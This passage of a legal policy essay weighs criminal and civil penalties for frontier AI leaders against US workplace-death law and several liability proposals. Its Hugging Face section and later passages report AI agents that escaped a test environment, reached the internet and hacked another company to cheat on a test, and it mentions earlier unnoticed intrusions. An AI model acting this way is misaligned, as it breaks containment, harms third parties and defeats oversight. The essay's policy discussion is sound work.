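California's felony law changed the maximum sentence, but staffing and the economy changed too, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. Congress raised the top civil penalty sevenfold in 1990, but the increase was national, so there is no obvious group of unaffected employers to compare against. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues called for randomised trials of enforcement methods in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*. A regulator can choose at random which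 employers to inspect or send a warning letter, but a legislature is unlikely to set maximum prison terms at random.

The studies may also understate how much a penalty's severity matters to the employers the death offence targets. Most violations are not willful, and a small fine may be enough for a manager who missed a hazard. Fastrack's foreman would have learned nothing from such a fine, because he already knew that his men needed fall protection and refused to provide it. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule is closer to the calculating employer in the simple model, so a heavier penalty might deter him even if it has no effect on the average plant.

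There is little evidence on such employers. The 70 repeat offenders the Times identified show that fines did not stop some of these employers, but they don't show what a longer sentence would have done. Only about one in 200 of the violations OSHA found in fiscal 2003 was willful, so a longer sentence could deter many employers from willful violations without noticeably changing the injury rate for all workplaces.

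## Whether a misdemeanour would deter the leaders of AI firms

The heads of frontier AI developers can hardly claim to have overlooked the dangers of their products, because their own companies publish documents about those dangers. If one of them skips a safety precaution, he has probably weighed the consequences. Studies of workplace penalties are least informative about people like that. There is also no record of how AI leaders respond to the threat of prison, because the American state laws written for frontier developers do not include prison terms.

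### What the leaders face now

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risks), follow it and report serious incidents. A company that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

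Illinois set the same limits in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also applies them to a developer that does not have an outside auditor check its compliance. Failing to file a disclosure statement costs another $1,000 a day.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company pays these fines too, and Article 101 does not provide for prison sentences.

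General criminal law applies to AI leaders too, but Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, rates the risk to developers as low. Most crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly or willfully. Some require only recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, but even that is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, a car with a design flaw in its fuel tank. They argued that Ford's executives knew about the flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

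When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The OSH Act, by contrast, covers the company and usually not the foreman.

People can be convicted for ignoring a risk if the warnings are specific enough. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. She knew of about 30 occasions when they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs, and she ignored advice to muzzle them. The dogs killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. Just Security suggests that, by analogy, a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping to cause specific and imminent harm, and still chose not to use a feasible safeguard.

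At least one bill in Congress would set a much harsher penalty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who also sponsors the Senate bill on workplace deaths, and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not left committee, would permanently ban AI systems far more capable than humans and temporarily halt some other advanced development. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). That is 40 times the six-month maximum for a first conviction under the workplace-death offence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026) compares the penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

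### The Hugging Face intrusion

Sanders's announcement referred to an incident that has also prompted most of the recent proposals on liability. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Slabe, the former policy adviser who helped introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, cites an independent investigation that found about 700 agents took part.

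Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which was a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded in *Lawfare* that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

A person who broke into Hugging Face in the same way would have committed several crimes, but Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely covers a break-in by software. Under federal law, a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, but an AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind in the legal sense.

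This gap may be smaller than it looks. In a discussion of the online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one reader pointed out that OpenAI would probably not have been prosecuted if a human employee had done the hacking. Another replied that the employee could have been prosecuted, and would probably have lost his job and his access to OpenAI's equipment. A model does not automatically face similar consequences.

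### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new offence for companies, based on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

In his version for AI, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system, even if only inside the company. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove anyone's intent or match the AI's behaviour to the definition of an existing crime such as hacking. The trial would mainly be about the quality of the company's safeguards, which the company knows far more about than the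 prosecutor does.

Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park*, the cases behind the responsible corporate officer doctrine, as American support for this. They support him only in part, because they leave the burden of proof with prosecutors, while Slabe would make the company prove its defence. He also cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A company can be punished under that law for poor precautions, but only if the failure was willful.

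The offence he proposes would not send any leader to prison, because only the company could be charged. He expects officers to care anyway, since a conviction would threaten their careers and reputations. A court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its compliance programme. For a company with one flagship product, losing that product could be far worse than a fine. Evidence from other industries gives less reason to expect that concern for reputation would deter officers, because punishing companies has had no consistent effect on corporate crime in general.

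Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, partly because courts have mostly limited it to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. He also thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and would discourage careful companies from doing useful work. He accepts strict liability for missed reporting deadlines and is sympathetic to it in civil suits over damage.

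Slabe's point about modest penalties could equally support a misdemeanour that covers individual leaders, like the one in food and drug law. He instead favours an offence for which a conviction carries more stigma, but which a company can avoid being convicted of if it took reasonable care.

### The rival proposals

Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would fix existing law instead of adding an offence. He argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's, just as an employee's does. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then not affect its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has described how complex and expensive it would be to investigate such a pattern.

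*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes a similar proposal. Whoever deploys an AI system would be criminally liable for its actions as if he had taken them himself, and where a crime requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had it. One critic in the discussion objected that a dog's owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that when a company is convicted, it is usually fined and its chief executive stays out of prison.

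That answer raises an awkward question another reader put to him: why not rely on civil liability if the defendants are mostly companies and the punishment is mostly money? Slabe has the better reply, arguing that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction declares the conduct wrong and allows a court to restrain or reform the company.

Gabriel Weil, whose work Slabe discusses, would rely on civil liability. He compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals, whose owner must pay for any harm they cause, however careful he was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill along these lines. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The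 developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties, but the outline mentions no crime.

Some legislators would reduce liability instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

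| Proposal | Who would be liable | What would decide fault | Prison for a company's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe | The company | Whether it can prove it took reasonable precautions | No |
| Diamantis | The company | A state of mind inferred from the AI's conduct | No |
| No-fault essay | Whoever deploys the AI | The AI's own intent, where the crime requires intent | Not expected |
| Future of Life Institute | Frontier developers | Nothing; civil liability is strict | No |
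| Sanders and Casar | Decision-makers and others | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

None of these proposals relies on the OSH Act. Slabe mentions workplace deaths only in passing, in describing his work in Australia. Weil and the Future of Life Institute use comparisons with wild animals, explosives and toxic chemicals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The comparisons below with the death offence therefore don't come from any of these sources, and nobody has tested them.

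### What a fine and a prison term are worth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $89,000 a minute. The ordinary maximum fine for a company whose willful violation kills a worker is $500,000, less than six minutes of that revenue. The $1 million maximum for a first violation under the state AI laws is about 11 minutes of revenue. The EU's limit, three per cent of annual revenue, would be $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

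Suppose a developer of that size skips a safety test required by its own framework to release a model a week early, and this raises its revenue for the week by 1%, or about $9 million. Even if an attorney general were certain to find out, sue and win the maximum penalty of $1 million, the extra revenue would exceed the penalty by about $8 million. More inspectors or keener prosecutors could not change that result, because punishment is already certain in this example.

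If the offence were a federal crime, a court could impose a fine of up to twice the resulting gain or loss. If the whole $9 million counted as gain, the maximum fine would rise from $500,000 to $18 million, and skipping the test would no longer pay. But prosecutors would have to show how much of the company's revenue came from releasing the model early, which a well-funded defendant would dispute at length. The statute lets a judge abandon the calculation if it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

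A six-month prison term is as serious for the head of a $47 billion AI business as for a contractor with one trench box, and the company cannot serve it for either of them. It might even harm the AI leader more, because his rivals could release several new models while he was away. A six-month maximum sentence is therefore much less outdated for AI firms than a $500,000 maximum fine, provided that the law covers their leaders at all.

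### What the workplace record suggests

Federal prosecutors often decline workplace death cases because they prefer to spend their time on felonies. They would probably be keener to charge the head of a famous AI company, even with a misdemeanour, though the nearest example, Don Blankenship, also faced felony charges. State officials have shown interest in OpenAI even though they have no AI offence to enforce. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls, according to Slabe.

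Less spectacular AI cases might be prosecuted even less often than workplace deaths. An OSHA inspector can measure a trench in an afternoon, but working out why hundreds of agents left a test environment takes specialists and the developer's own records. That extra work gives prosecutors even more reason to avoid charging a crime with a short maximum sentence. Under the state AI laws, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so no other agency or injured person can seek it if that office is busy or reluctant.

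The OSH Act's record is a clearer guide on who should be liable. Its use of the word "employer" excludes most managers of large companies, and a longer sentence would not change that. Most AI proposals have the same problem, because only the company could be charged under them. If a legislature wants leaders to fear prison, it has to explicitly make them liable, for example by covering any officer with the authority to prevent the violation. Judges read "employer" narrowly in *Doig* and *Shear*, so the legislature could not safely rely on them to read a word like "developer" broadly enough to include those officers.

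The death offence also applies only if a worker dies. A similar AI offence would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which killed nobody. State AI laws partly avoid this problem. California can penalise a company for failing to follow its plan for catastrophic risks, even if nobody has been hurt. The state defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

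There is also some pressure to limit AI safety laws to actual or very large harms. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft federal law would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Slabe's offence and the Future of Life Institute's bill both require harm to have happened, so neither would punish a company that took a grave risk but happened to cause no harm.

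Proving willfulness would be easier against an AI leader in one respect, because developers write so much down. A prosecutor could point to a safety framework that listed the danger, test results that confirmed it and objections from staff. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the state requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to show those reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a report need not be shown to an officer it accuses. A chief executive who had received such a report would find it hard to claim ignorance of the danger.

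He also could not easily call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable. Two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, described a similar escape as an example of careless development. In their scenario, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines.

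It is much less clear what rule the leader would have broken. The death offence depends on detailed OSHA standards, but AI developers have few binding technical standards, and the state laws mostly hold each company to a framework it wrote itself. A company could write that framework vaguely and then argue for a favourable reading of it, a defence that *Ladish* left open to employers. A leader who ignored an obvious danger that the framework did not mention would also escape criminal liability, like an employer who breaches only the general duty clause.

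Leaders might also avoid learning about dangers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" behind formal compliance. If AI executives can go to prison only for dangers they knew about, their lawyers may advise them to commission fewer tests or keep the results from senior staff. A reader of the no-fault essay made the same complaint about negligence rules, under which a company's own research into risks can become evidence against it. Slabe's offence would reduce this incentive, because a company that had avoided testing its model would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

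The history of AI penalties so far gives little support to the idea of starting low and raising them later. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill. New York reduced its penalties after its legislature had passed the law. The version in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026) allows up to $10 million, but amendments in 2026 lowered this to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

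An earlier California bill, which never became law, had a better way of keeping penalties up to date. It would have capped them at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The first penalty for a model that used $1 billion of computing power could have reached $100 million, and the cap would have grown with the industry without another vote.

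Congress could also stop states from raising their own penalties for leaders of AI firms, the way California raised its penalties for workplace deaths. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require audits and incident reports under a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). If that standard replaced state law and set a low penalty, supporters of a higher penalty would have to win in Congress, where the bills on workplace deaths have failed for more than 20 years.

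### Why a short sentence might be enough

OSHA can inspect only a small fraction of the country's workplaces, but there are so few frontier developers that an agency could examine every one each year. Journalists, researchers and rival companies also follow them closely. A leader with an even chance of serving six months for breaking the rules would face an expected term of 91 days. The expected term for willful violations that killed workers from 1982 to 2002 was at most 1.3 days.

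The chance of being caught might be lower than all this attention suggests. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed. An outside inspector would probably have missed them too. A high chance of punishment would depend on access to what happens inside these companies, not just to what they publish.

A conviction could also harm an AI leader far more than the sentence itself. Leaders of AI firms need investors, large customers and governments to trust their judgement, and few of them would ignore a criminal record for endangering the public. The Purdue executives lost much of their careers over a misdemeanour. A legislature could make such losses more certain by barring convicted leaders from running a frontier developer for several years.

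The best case for a misdemeanour combines these advantages with strict liability, which courts tolerate when the maximum sentence is short. A prosecutor would not have to prove what the chief executive knew. A leader who faced a real chance of a few months in prison, and could not escape liability by staying ignorant, might well take more care than one who faced ten years for a crime that nobody could prove.

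This would put some leaders at risk of prison for mistakes they had tried to prevent, and fear of prison may also make leaders less open. Much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions of their own. If each disclosure might send the chief executive to prison, his lawyers would recommend saying as little as the law allowed. McKeon made a similar argument about workplace safety in 2009, and it is stronger for AI because regulators have so few inspectors. A law could partly address this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a defence or as grounds for a lighter sentence, and by making concealment a felony.

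### Why it might not be

Some of the harms people fear from AI are so large that punishment afterwards may make little difference. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company cannot pay more in civil damages than it is worth, so the threat of being sued gives it no financial reason to guard against harms beyond that amount. If a fraction of $1 trillion in damage would bankrupt a company, it loses no more by causing the full $1 trillion.

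The threat of prison also has a limited power to deter. If a single violation killed thousands of people, a six-month sentence for the chief executive would be absurdly short, but even 20 years would be tiny compared with the harm. A leader who thinks such a disaster is very unlikely will give either sentence almost no weight. If he is wrong, the punishment will come too late to prevent the deaths.

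Nuclear power has faced the same difficulty. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped American operators' liability for accidents at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could cause. They conclude that managing such risks has to begin before the harm, with documented safety practices that outsiders can check.

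A criminal law could follow the same principle by punishing a leader for ignoring a precaution, whether or not harm resulted, as mine-safety law already does. An AI law might make it a crime to test a model that can hack other systems if the test lacks the required containment. Prosecutors could then have considered whether OpenAI's test was a crime as soon as it began, and the charge would not depend on the size of any later disaster. But legislators would first have to write the containment standard.

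Competition is a harder problem for deterrence. AI leaders may believe that a lead of a few months will decide which company dominates the industry, whereas a contractor who finishes a trench a day early does not usually win the whole market. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that careless practices at one company can spread by weakening its rivals' incentives to be careful. A leader under that pressure could rationally accept a substantial risk of six months in prison. He might accept a risk of several years, especially if he thinks someone less responsible will otherwise build the technology.

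A penalty that applies to every competitor reduces this pressure, because no company gains by being the first to ignore it. Uhlmann made much the same case for workplace penalties. Even a short sentence might be enough if most leaders would prefer to go more slowly and only need assurance that the others will too. That assurance would not cover developers in countries without such a law, so a leader who sees them as his main rivals would still have a reason to hurry.

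A power to stop the model would be more useful against someone that determined than a longer prison sentence. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation in advance over civil suits if they had to pick one, and they mention requiring companies to get a licence before developing or releasing the most dangerous systems. The Sanders and Casar bill includes a power to stop models alongside its prison terms. Companies would need government approval before deploying an advanced model, and a new department could order a dangerous one disconnected from the internet or shut down.
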